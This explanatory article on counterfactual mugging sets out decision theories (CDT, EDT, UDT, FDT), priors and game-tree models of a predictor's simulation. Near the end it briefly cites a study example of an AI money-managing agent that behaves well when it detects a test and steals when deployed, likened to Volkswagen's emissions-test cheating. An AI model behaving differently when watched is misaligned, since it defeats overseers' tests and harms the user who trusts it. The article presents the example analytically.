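# Counterfactual mugging and whether the predictor's simulation may be modelled as a decision of the player's

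## What is counterfactual mugging?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose under uncertainty. A predictor that never lies tosses a coin, sees it land tails, and asks a player for $100. It adds that on heads it would have given the player $10,000, but only if the player is someone who would pay the $100 on tails. Paying now gains the player nothing, because the coin has already landed tails. Yet anyone choosing a response before the toss would have chosen to pay, because an even chance of gaining $10,000 far outweighs an even chance of losing $100. People who have studied the case disagree about which of these considerations should decide what the player does. The case is therefore useful for distinguishing theories of rational choice that agree about most everyday decisions.

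### Nesov's problem

Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in March 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and decisions. His predictor is Omega, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* describes as a superintelligence from another galaxy that comes to Earth and plays a strange game with people. In Nesov's story, Omega announces that it has just tossed a fair coin, that the coin came up tails, and that it is therefore asking for $100. It then explains what it would have done if the coin had come up heads.

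Nearly all of the problem's stipulations rule out an easy answer. Omega is absolutely honest and the player knows it, so the player cannot refuse on the suspicion that there was no coin or no $10,000. Omega can also predict what the player would do if asked. It needs this ability because on heads it never asks and must rely on its prediction. Nesov leaves open how Omega makes the prediction. One obvious method is to run a simulated copy of the player, and much of the later argument is about that copy.

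Paying has no side benefits either, because the player's choice changes nothing else in the world and Omega will never come back. If Omega returned every week, a player with a record of paying would collect $10,000 on about half of the visits, and the $100 would look like an ordinary investment. One commenter on Nesov's post remarked that paying is far less unintuitive in a repeated game.

The player also could not have prepared, because in Nesov's version they first hear of the game after the coin has landed. Nesov describes how someone could prepare by signing a contract with a third party and agreeing to forfeit $1,000 if they refuse Omega's request. If the coin then came up tails, they would lose $100 by paying Omega or $1,000 by refusing, so paying would be the obvious choice.

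The last stipulation, in a postscript, rules out a quantum coin. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If Omega's coin were a quantum device, half of the branches would contain a version of the player who saw heads, and that version would win a real $10,000 if the player were disposed to pay. Nesov therefore stipulates that the coin is deterministic, that it lands tails in the overwhelming majority of branches, and that the player does not care about the rest.

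A deterministic coin can still be fair in the sense the problem needs. The probability of one half describes what someone who has not seen the coin should expect, and it does not require the coin to have had any physical chance of landing the other way. Omega must also not have chosen to play because it foresaw tails, a condition Nesov does not spell out. If Omega offered the game only on coins it knew would land tails, a player thinking about the offer in advance would have no reason to give heads any weight.

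### The sum before the toss and the loss after it

Nesov calculates from the player's point of view before the toss. Decision theorists call this an *ex ante* judgement. The player evaluates a *policy*, a rule that fixes what to do in each situation the player could be in. Only one situation here calls for a choice, so there are two policies to compare.

| Policy | Tails | Heads | Expected value before the toss |
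|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The figure in the top row is −$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950. No single player receives that amount. If a thousand payers each meet Omega once, about five hundred lose $100 and about five hundred gain $10,000, for an average gain of about $4,950, while a thousand refusers would gain and lose nothing.

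With these stakes, the policy of paying keeps its advantage as long as the probability of heads is above 1 in 101. If the coin is fair and Omega predicts payers and refusers equally well, paying is still the better policy when Omega's accuracy is just over 50.5 per cent. Disputing the numbers is therefore not a promising way to avoid the problem.

After tails, the same player can calculate differently. Paying costs $100 for certain, refusing costs nothing, and the $10,000 is left out because the player has seen tails and now gives heads a probability of zero. Revising one's probabilities after an observation and then choosing by the revised ones is called *updating*. Both calculations are arithmetically correct. Nesov ended his post by asking readers whether giving up the $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is "an example of winning".

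### Earlier versions

The idea was in circulation before Nesov named it. A commenter on his post pointed out that in 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a very similar case from Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. In von Korff's case, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day. If he meets a beggar, he may give a penny or keep it. If he meets a god, he receives a gold coin if and only if he would have given a penny had he met a beggar instead. A traveller who cares only about himself seems to have no reason to give the beggar anything, yet planning to give is better for someone who does not know which he will meet.

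Von Korff had come to the case from a general rule, which was to plan all your future decisions now, so as to maximise expected utility as you see it now, and then stick to the plan. Following the rule means giving the penny. Easwaran thought that very odd behaviour, though he granted that it seemed the best overall plan. In its favour, Von Korff remarked that if people could get food in no other way, everyone would see the generous doing well and generosity would spread. That depends on travellers meeting beggars and gods every day, whereas the encounter in Nesov's version isn't repeated. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) contains another related but more complicated problem, with two simulations and an agent who has to deduce how the coin fell.

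### Newcomb's problem

All of these cases descend from a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to William Newcomb. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which an agent may take either two boxes or only the second. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. The argument for taking only box B is that people who do so nearly always find the million. The argument for taking both is that the contents are now fixed, and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than box B alone.

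In both problems the payoff depends on a prediction of the player's own choice. In Newcomb's problem the player doesn't yet know what was predicted, so leaving the $1,000 can still be evidence that the million is there. But Nesov's player chooses after learning that the coin fell on the side that offered no prize, so paying cannot be evidence of any money to come.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Christopher Meacham, 2009) discusses a case that falls between Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. It is a version of Newcomb's problem, due to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. People disposed to leave the $1,000 whatever they see still tend to end up rich, in the same world where they give up the $1,000. In counterfactual mugging, the player who saw tails pays, and the reward goes to a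 player who saw heads, who does not exist because the coin landed tails.

### Three decision theories

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist takes both boxes because the choice can't change what the predictor put in them. Taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one, however likely the agent thinks it is that the million is there.

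Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news. Leaving the $1,000 behind is strong evidence that box B is full, so EDT recommends taking only that box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected winnings are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

Meacham shows how close the two theories are by writing them as one formula. The expected utility of an act *a* is

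EU(*a*) = Σ cr(*w* : *a*) × u(*w*),

where the sum runs over every way *w* that the world might be, u(*w*) measures how much the agent values that world, and cr(*w* : *a*) is the agent's probability for *w* on the supposition of *a*. If cr(*w* : *a*) is the probability of *w* given that one does *a*, the formula yields EDT. If it is the probability that *w* would come about were one to do *a*, the formula yields CDT. Either way the agent uses the probabilities held at the time of acting, with everything observed so far already built in.

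Updateless decision theory (UDT) departs from both on that point. It is the view that one should follow the policy that is best by one's prior probabilities, whatever one has since observed. In other words, one should act as one would have committed to acting, given the chance, before seeing any evidence. The gain can be large. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives expected winnings of $11,000 for CDT and EDT agents who can see into both boxes, and $990,010 for agents who have bound themselves to take only the second box if it is full. A UDT agent does equally well even with no opportunity to bind itself, because it acts as it would have bound itself to act.

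An updateless agent still responds to evidence, though the name can suggest otherwise. Meacham makes this point about his own *committal decision theory*, an academic theory closely related to UDT that he described two months after Nesov's post. His rule scores whole strategies by the agent's initial probabilities, and a strategy can prescribe different acts for different discoveries. What the agent learns can therefore change how it acts, but the agent does not use it to re-score the strategies.

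Suppose the player in counterfactual mugging is certain that they are in the real world and that the real toss came up tails (later arguments question that certainty). Paying then only causes a loss of $100 and is not evidence of anything good, so CDT and EDT, which disagree about Newcomb's problem, both favour keeping the money. A follower of UDT compares the two rows of the table above and pays.

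### Game trees

Much of the dispute is about how to draw the problem, which is usually done with a game tree. A simple bet shows the parts of a tree. A dealer shuffles a red card and a black card and lays one face down. The player can pass or bet that the card is red, winning $2 if it is and losing $1 if it is black.

The tree starts at a *chance node*, where the branch is random, here red or black with probability one half each. Each branch leads to a *decision node*, where the player bets or passes. Every path ends in a *leaf*, which gives the payoff. Betting pays $2 if the card is red and −$1 if it is black, and passing pays $0 either way. Since the card is face down, the player cannot tell the two decision nodes apart. They therefore form one *information set*, and the player has to do the same thing at both. Without randomising, the player has two policies, betting and passing, with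 expected payoffs of $0.50 and $0.

Now let the dealer turn the card face up before the player decides. The branches and payoffs stay as they were, but each decision node becomes an information set of its own, and there are four policies:

- bet on either card, worth $0.50
- bet only on red, worth $1
- bet only on black, worth −$0.50
- never bet, worth $0

The best policy to choose before seeing the card is to bet only on red. A player who waits to see the card, updates and then picks the better act will also bet only on red. In a bet like this, it makes no difference whether the player chooses a policy beforehand or an act afterwards.

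The two methods agree here because the payoff at each leaf depends only on the path to that leaf. The policy's total is the sum of a red part and a black part, and the player can improve each without affecting the other. The tree for counterfactual mugging also begins with a chance node, and its tails branch leads to a decision node with leaves at −$100 and $0. But on the heads branch the player decides nothing, and the payoff is $10,000 or $0 depending on what the player would do at the tails node. An ordinary game tree cannot represent this dependence between branches.

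## Should the player pay?

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. People who would refuse Omega accept both figures but deny that they give a player who has already seen tails any reason to pay. An argument for paying therefore has to show why the policy's value before the toss is a reason to pay after it.

### From the policy to the payment

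In one argument for paying, a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* asked readers to imagine that the coin lands heads and Omega apologises. Omega explains that it would have given the player $10,000, but it simulated the player's response to tails and the simulated player refused to pay. Anyone hearing this would wish they had been the sort of person who pays. The commenter concluded that if you want to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y, you should do X when Y happens.

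Another commenter replied that heads and tails are no longer equally likely once the player has seen tails. Being a payer was valuable while heads was still possible, but the player can no longer benefit from it.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who leaves the $1,000 behind learns that they were the kind of person the predictor rewards. If a player refuses to pay Omega after the coin lands tails, they learn only that nothing had committed them to paying, and they are better off without that commitment on tails because they keep their money.

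Another comment on Nesov's post gives an everyday example meant to have the same structure. A lottery company has two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys one of the tickets for you with his own money. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Two people who replied thought you would owe it to him, one of them because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But unlike in counterfactual mugging, you have a friendship with Bob to look after and may want him to do you such favours again, and nothing in the story makes the winnings depend on your willingness to cover a loss. The intuition that you should repay Bob may come from these differences, in which case it doesn't support paying Omega.

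### Changing oneself in advance

A stronger argument starts with agents who would refuse to pay. Suppose a CDT agent thinks it may meet Omega next week. Making itself into a payer today will affect Omega's later prediction, so the change is worth making by the agent's own causal standard. An EDT agent reaches the same conclusion because the change is good news about the prediction. LessWrong's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* therefore describes both theories as dynamically inconsistent about counterfactual mugging, because their followers refuse when Omega asks but would see the value of agreeing if someone asked them beforehand.

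An agent cannot foresee every such offer and prepare for each one separately, but it can make a single general resolution to act from now on as it would now wish to have committed itself to act. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) calls the resulting agents "Son of CDT" and "Son of EDT". Both pay in future counterfactual muggings, though neither needed any initial sympathy for UDT.

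The argument does not apply to every player, though. Nesov's player hears of the game after the toss and may never have made a general resolution. The same essay describes such a player as "born into" the problem, and points out that becoming Son of CDT after Omega has asked for the money gives the player no reason to pay.

The two kinds of successor also differ when the agent changes itself after the prediction. Suppose Omega makes its prediction on Monday, the agent changes itself on Tuesday, and Omega asks for the money on Wednesday. Son of CDT refuses, because Tuesday's change cannot have caused Monday's prediction. Son of EDT can still conclude that it should pay, because the change is evidence about what Omega predicted.

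Defenders of paying can try to extend the argument to an unprepared player by asking what makes a change of plan reasonable. If I plan to go to the shop and then learn that it is closed, I should stay at home. But it would be odd to plan to go even if the shop were closed, and then stay at home on learning that it was closed, since I had already allowed for that news in my plan. A CDT agent changes its plan in this second way when it faces Omega. Its best plan includes paying on tails, but it abandons that plan on learning that the coin landed tails.

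The plan and the later choice do conflict, but that does not settle which should give way. The answer depends mostly on the standard we use to compare theories. If we compare them by the results we expect now, we will prefer one that pays. An EDT agent that compares them by how well they do on the evidence available at each moment of choice will choose EDT again.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

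In Nesov's game, a payer who sees tails always finishes $100 behind a refuser who sees tails. A symmetrical version removes this feature. Omega tosses a fair coin, announces the result and asks for $100 whichever side is up. It then gives the player $10,000 if it predicts that they would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected value before the toss |
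|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 | $0 |

This game is known as the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Here the two people are the player who sees one side of the coin and the player who would have seen the other. Refusing saves $100 on either side, but people who refuse on both sides get nothing, while people who pay on both get $9,900. A commenter on *Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition* (2010) had proposed a similar game, in which Omega forces the player into a prisoner's dilemma against the version of themselves who saw the other side.

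In the original game, a player who refuses to pay can explain missing the prize by saying that it belongs to a world that is not actual. That explanation fails in the symmetrical game, because a player who refuses misses out on $9,900 in the actual world however the coin lands. This counts against a general rule of ignoring what one would have done if one had observed something else.

However, a player can pay in the symmetrical game without caring about any world but the actual one. Suppose they think the coin's result makes no difference to their reasoning. Their decision to pay on tails is then strong evidence that they would have paid on heads, and so that Omega is about to give them $10,000. An EDT agent who believes this pays because paying is good news. In Nesov's game, no decision on tails could bring such news, so even if players should pay in the symmetrical game, it doesn't follow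 that they should pay in Nesov's.

One proposed repair has Omega ask for $100 on heads and $200 on tails. The two situations then differ in a way that matters to the player, so a decision on one side does not automatically reveal the decision on the other. People who pay on both sides still finish ahead, by $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails. But an extra $100 will change few people's minds when the prize is $10,000, so most players could still expect to make the same decision on both sides. A larger difference, such as asking for $5,000 on tails, would serve the argument better. Payers would still finish $5,000 ahead on tails, but a player might well pay on one side and refuse on the other.

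A side bet can guarantee the same gain in Nesov's original game. Before the toss, a payer stakes $5,050 on tails at even odds. On heads they receive $10,000 from Omega and lose the bet, which leaves $4,950. On tails they win $5,050 and pay Omega $100, which also leaves $4,950. Whatever a refuser bets on the coin, a payer can adjust their own bet to finish $4,950 ahead of the refuser whichever way the coin lands. But the payer has to know about the game before the toss to place the bet, and someone who knew about it then could have committed to paying.

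### The case for refusing

The case for refusing rests on the principle, sometimes called Guaranteed Payoffs, that someone who is certain what each option will bring should take the one that brings the most. On this principle, a player who is certain the coin landed tails should keep the $100. They can admit that they would have missed out on $10,000 if it had landed heads and still consider this irrelevant, because they compare their options given what they already know.

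In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky advises that rational agents should win and should not cling to any particular way of reasoning. He uses this advice to defend taking one box, since people who do so walk away richer. A player who has seen tails can use the same advice to defend keeping the $100, so it does not settle whether the player should pay.

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) explains that it is consistent to recommend commitment before the toss and refusal afterwards, because the agent has different options in the two cases. An EDT agent chooses the best action available to it. If it can commit itself before the toss, committing is best. If it never had that chance, it can only pay or refuse, and refusing is best. DiGiovanni sees no reason for someone who made no commitment before the toss to keep deciding from that earlier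 standpoint.

He acknowledges that some people will accept as a basic principle that decisions should be optimal from the earlier standpoint, and he does not claim to refute them. Given his answer, though, the expected gain of $4,950 persuades only someone who already accepts that principle, because a refuser can agree with every step of the calculation and still keep the money.

The principle is harder to follow when the stakes are larger. Suppose Omega would have saved your life on heads, and on tails it asks to cut off your hand. Many people would accept this arrangement in advance but be very tempted to keep the hand once the coin had landed tails. Readers who would give up $100 without much thought may be reacting to how small the sum is.

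A player might also pay because they care about what happens in the world where the coin landed heads. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* treats this as a separate reason for paying, and it can move even a player born into the problem, provided they give enough credence to the existence of such a world. It does not move an orthodox CDT agent, since a payment on tails has no effects in the other world. Nor does it help with a player who, as Nesov stipulates, does not care about the rare branches that saw heads. (The thought that the player may themselves be Omega's simulated copy provides another motive, and raises questions of its own.)

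Part of the dispute may be about words. Both sides agree that it is better to be disposed to pay, that one should commit to paying if one gets the chance, and that on tails the refuser ends up with more money. They could agree on all this and still differ over whether to call the payment rational or an irrational act that flows from a disposition worth having. The player still has to decide whether to hand over $100, however we use the word "rational". *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* goes further and moves the reason for paying outside decision theory, to something like cooperation with one's past self. This fits a player who once resolved to pay better than it fits Nesov's player, whose past self never heard of the game and asked nothing of them.

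### What the decision theories recommend

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes how a CDT agent uses a graph of causes and effects to evaluate its options. The agent finds the node for its own act, cuts the arrows that lead into it, sets it to each option in turn and follows the consequences forward. Paying Omega does not affect the coin, so a CDT agent that has seen tails refuses. An EDT agent also refuses, because its choice gives it no new evidence about a coin it has already seen.

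The two theories give different answers in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Let *q* be a CDT agent's probability that Omega expects it to pay if the coin lands the other way. Refusing is worth 10,000*q* dollars and paying is worth 100 dollars less, so the agent refuses whatever *q* is. Soares and Fallenstein work through the same reasoning for two identical programs in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. They count the result against CDT because the programs cannot act differently and would both do better by cooperating.

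They also describe a problem for EDT, which they call Evidential Blackmail. An agent with large investments thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal, and sends a message asking for $100 million in exactly two circumstances:

- there is no scandal, and the agent would pay on receiving the message
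- there is a scandal, and the agent would refuse

An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But paying does not prevent a scandal. An agent whose policy is to pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars. An agent whose policy is to refuse loses only 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million on average. A UDT agent compares these policies and refuses, so its willingness to pay Omega does not mean that it will pay anyone who asks for money.

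| Agent | Counterfactual mugging | Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | Evidential Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| EDT | Refuses | Pays if its decisions on the two sides go together | Pays |
| UDT | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

In Soares and Fallenstein's companion case, Counterfactual Blackmail, a researcher has a computer virus that will cost both parties at least $150 million unless the agent sends $100 million within a day. The researcher releases the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays because $100 million is the smaller loss. An agent that would refuse never faces the threat. The case supports choosing by policy, but doing so requires less of the agent than in counterfactual mugging. With a perfect predictor, the agent never has to refuse and bear the loss, whereas about half of the people willing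 to pay Omega lose $100.

Timeless decision theory (TDT), an earlier proposal of Yudkowsky's, is harder to classify. A TDT agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of the abstract computation behind its choice. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor's model of the agent produces the same output as the agent itself. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory*, the TDT agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging because it asks what it would have committed to given everything it has observed so far, including tails. Participants in the discussion *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* were less sure. One called the theory underspecified and reported Nesov's claim that it can be set up by hand to pay, but others doubted that claim.

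Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017, leaves a similar choice open. An FDT agent acts as though it were choosing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside an accurate prediction. It pays Omega if it compares whole policies by its prior probabilities, but refuses if it first updates on tails, because it has then ruled out the prize. People often count FDT as a version of UDT, which suggests that it compares policies and pays. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to compute the probability of outcomes if a procedure gave an output it does not actually give. They also identify this as the theory's main open question.

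### Whose prior?

An agent following UDT pays because its prior gives heads a probability of one half, but the source of that prior is open to question. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) replaces the coin with an urn that contains one marble, either red or blue. Omega looks inside. If the marble is red, it may give the player 1,000 units of utility, and if the marble is blue, it asks for 1,000, so paying is the better policy only if red is more likely than blue. The player has studied the urn for years, and their estimate of that probability has risen and fallen. Omega also shows them the prices from a prediction market on the colour, which they hadn't known existed.

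Suppose the player gave red a probability of 60 per cent last year and 45 per cent yesterday. They should pay according to last year's probability but refuse according to yesterday's. One commenter suggested using the player's current probability. That works until Omega reveals the marble. The player's probability for red then drops to zero, and following the advice amounts to ordinary updating.

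The prior also has to cover which predictors exist. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, a predictor that is as trustworthy as Omega but rewards the opposite disposition. No-mega asks you for nothing, and gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have refused if Omega had asked you for $100 and you had not met No-mega.

Now imagine a box from which No-mega will emerge with probability *p* and Omega with probability 1 − *p*. Before opening it, you may commit yourself to paying or refusing Omega. A payer gets nothing from No-mega and an average of $4,950 from Omega. A refuser gets $10,000 from No-mega and nothing from Omega. Paying is therefore the better policy only if

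4,950(1 − *p*) > 10,000*p*,

which means that *p* must be below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. If the two predictors are equally likely, payers average $2,475 and refusers average $5,000.

A player who updates on having met Omega can disregard No-mega, but updating on the coin would also rule out heads. *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* presents this as a dilemma. If the agent updates on meeting Omega, it needs a reason not to update on the coin too. If it does not update at all, it should follow the policy that was best before it had learned anything about the world, and nobody has shown that this policy pays Omega.

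An updateless agent can still follow the rule "pay if Omega asks, unless I know that No-mega is around", so Yudkowsky said he would win No-mega's prize if No-mega asked what he would do knowing about No-mega. The rule doesn't help against a No-mega who predicts what the player would do without knowing about No-mega, because the same response to Omega then determines both prizes, and the player can't win both.

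A different reply appeals to simplicity. Some formal priors halve the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to describe it. Describing No-mega requires describing Omega's game as well, so such a prior may give No-mega far less weight. The reply works only if one accepts such a prior and No-mega's description is in fact longer.

The best reply for Nesov's problem is that a thought experiment may specify its own prior. Anyone allowed to add predictors can reverse the verdict in any decision problem, and can then reverse it again by adding a predictor who gives $50,000 to people willing to pay Omega. Nesov's problem includes Omega but not No-mega, so a UDT agent who takes the problem as given should pay. No-mega remains a difficulty outside the thought experiment, because an agent whose policy must cover every possible situation can't decide whether to pay Omega until it has considered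 all the other beings who might care whether it pays.

Another difficulty is that Nesov's figure of $4,950 depends on combining the player's present knowledge of Omega with ignorance of how the coin landed. His player never had both at once, because they learn of the game and the result in the same conversation. Going back to what they believed an hour earlier would remove their knowledge of the result, but also their knowledge of Omega. Going back to childhood may restore a religion they have since given up, and few adults would want to follow the policy that seemed best to them at six.

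Self-modification fixes the agent's prior at the moment it changes itself, so the prior includes everything it knew by then. If a programmer builds a UDT agent and includes the fact that a certain coin landed tails, the agent will refuse a mugging based on that coin. A programmer who knows the result and cares only about the actual world has no reason to build it differently. Meacham's initial probabilities aren't tied to a date, so they can apply even to a player who never had a chance to prepare, but anyone who uses them has to say what they are and why they should guide a person who never held them. Under either approach, someone who adopts an updateless policy on Monday will pay for coins that Omega tosses on Tuesday. If they already know that a coin landed tails on Sunday, they will pay for that one only if their prior leaves out that result.

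## How is the problem drawn as a decision tree, and can the simulation be left out?

In the plain tree for counterfactual mugging, the heads branch leads straight to a leaf. That leaf cannot be assigned a single payoff, because the player should receive $10,000 there only if they would pay on tails.

The rules for drawing game trees, which game theorists also call *extensive-form games*, offer no way round this. In the standard definition, which Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, set out, each leaf has one payoff and each chance node has fixed probabilities. To find what a strategy is worth, you multiply the payoff at each leaf by the probability of reaching it and add up the results. Suppose the player pays with probability *q* when asked, and let *h* be the payoff at the heads leaf. The strategy is then worth

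½*h* + ½(−100*q*) = ½*h* − 50*q*.

Whatever number we choose for *h*, the player does best with *q* = 0. If *h* is 10,000, for example, a refuser expects $5,000 and a payer $4,950. But in Nesov's problem the payoff on heads also depends on *q*. It averages 10,000*q*, so the strategy is worth 5,000*q* − 50*q* = 4,950*q*, and the player does best with *q* = 1. Drawing the plain tree therefore commits us to refusing before we calculate anything.

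There are two ways to try to patch the tree. One is to replace the heads leaf with a chance node that pays $10,000 with probability *q*, but the definition requires chance probabilities to stay the same whatever the player does. The other is to add a decision node before the toss, where the player can commit to paying. This tree is legitimate but describes a different problem, because Nesov's player has no such choice before the toss.

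### Slepnev's model

In *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (February 2014), Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, dealt with the difficulty by using a game tree with one player, chance nodes and information sets. The tree allows *imperfect recall*, meaning the player may reach an information set without being able to tell which ones they have already passed through. The player follows a *behavioural strategy*, which assigns a probability to each action at each information set, and randomises afresh at each node. The solution is the behavioural strategy with the highest expected value, calculated from the start of the tree.

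This models UDT because the player chooses one strategy for the whole tree, using the probabilities at the start, and never re-evaluates it. The player also never needs to assign probabilities to the different nodes in an information set.

One of Slepnev's examples involving several people is Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem, which also appears in *SUDT*, the Benja Fallenstein post that inspired Slepnev's. Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on its rare side. If the rare side comes up, Omega asks all of them to name a side. Otherwise Omega asks one person, chosen at random. The outcome is good for everybody if everyone Omega asks names the side that came up, and disastrous otherwise.

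A person whom Omega asks can infer that the rare side came up, with odds of about 1,000 to 1, since they would have had only a one in a million chance of being asked if the common side had come up. But if everybody follows this reasoning and names the rare side, things go well only once in a thousand tosses, compared with 999 times if everybody names the common side. Slepnev gets the common side as the answer by treating the million people as one player, which is natural when they all want the same outcome. He puts their decisions one after another in the tree and groups them into information sets.

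He treats counterfactual mugging similarly. To write it as an extensive-form game, he says, one "must include a decision node for Omega's simulation of the player". With that node, the player should pay under his model. He reports that some people accept the node, while others feel that it leads to confusing questions about what it means to observe something, especially if the coin is a mathematical fact the player could calculate. It might also matter that every decision in Psy-Kosh's problem belongs to a person whom Omega might really ask, while a simulation may not count as such a person.

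### Simulating the player after heads

Slepnev does not draw the tree, and it can be drawn in more than one way. In the simplest version, Omega runs its simulation only after heads, the only case where it needs to.

The coin comes first in this *late-simulation tree*. If it lands tails, Omega asks the real player for $100, and the leaves are −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. If it lands heads, Omega starts a simulated copy of the player, tells it that the coin landed tails and asks it for $100. The leaf after the copy pays is worth $10,000 to the player, and the leaf after it refuses is worth nothing. The copy and the player have exactly the same experience, so their two decision nodes form one information set. A player who pays with probability *q* expects

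½(10,000*q*) + ½(−100*q*) = 4,950*q*.

This is an ordinary bet on a coin that the player has not seen. Paying wins $10,000 if the coin landed heads and loses $100 if it landed tails. The bet has the same structure as the one on the face-down card. It is a good bet whether the player chooses in advance or at the table, and seeing this does not require UDT.

The late-simulation tree doesn't settle the disagreement, though. A player who refuses to pay does so because they know the coin landed tails. In the tree, the player doesn't know this, because after heads the simulated player would also hear Omega announce tails. Someone who uses the tree to argue for paying therefore rejects the refuser's premise and has to defend the claim that the player could be the simulated one.

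The shared information set matters as much as the extra node. If we keep both nodes but let the player tell them apart, the player has four policies.

| In the simulation | In reality | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | $4,950 |
| Pay | Refuse | $5,000 |
| Refuse | Pay | −$50 |
| Refuse | Refuse | $0 |

The best policy is to pay in the simulation and refuse in reality. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) contains a similar example, in which a user wants an AI agent to manage their money but first runs it once in a simulation to see whether it steals. This can be modelled as a team of two players, one in the simulation and one in reality. If the players know their roles, the simulated one can behave well and the real one can steal. To rule this out, the roles have to be assigned at random and kept secret from the players.

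*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in some diesel cars similarly detected when the car was undergoing an emissions test. Omega would mispredict a player who could detect the simulation, but Nesov stipulates that Omega predicts reliably. If we have already accepted the simulation node, his stipulation gives us some reason to put the two nodes in one information set.

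### Simulating the player before the toss

Omega might instead run the simulation first and toss the coin afterwards. The *early-simulation tree* starts with the copy's decision, and the coin toss follows whichever choice the copy makes. On heads, the game ends, and the player gets $10,000 if the copy paid and nothing if it refused. On tails, Omega asks the real player, who pays $100 or keeps it. The copy's node and the real player's two nodes belong to one information set.

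If the coin lands tails, the path passes through the same information set twice, once in the simulation and once in reality. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call this *absentmindedness*, after a problem about an absentminded driver.

The driver is in a bar, planning his journey home. He needs to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. He gets 0 if he plans always to exit and 1 if he plans never to exit, so no plan without randomising gets him home.

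He can do better with a coin. If he continues with probability *p* at each intersection, he reaches home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and the motel with probability *p*², so he expects

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

Tossing a fair coin at each intersection gives him 1.25. The best plan is to continue two-thirds of the time, which gives him 4/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein found the problem paradoxical because the driver seems to have reason to drop a good plan when nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose he can't randomise, so he plans never to exit. When he comes to an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, and calculates that exiting is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he expects from the motel. But he knew in the bar that he would come to an intersection and think this. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply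 that the considerations at the two stages differ but are consistent when analysed carefully. Slepnev sides with the plan made in the bar, because his model evaluates strategies only from the start. The opposing view depends on how probable the driver should think each intersection is, and the same question arises about the player and the copy.

The early-simulation tree shares the driver's absentmindedness, but randomising does not help the player. The real player can pay after the copy has paid or after the copy has refused, so the loss on tails is

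½ × 100 × [*q*² + (1 − *q*)*q*] = 50*q*.

The squared terms cancel because no payoff in the mugging depends on both decisions. The copy's decision affects the payoff only on heads, and the player's only on tails. The player therefore again expects 5,000*q* − 50*q* = 4,950*q*. The driver's squared terms remain because he gets home only if he does different things at the two intersections.

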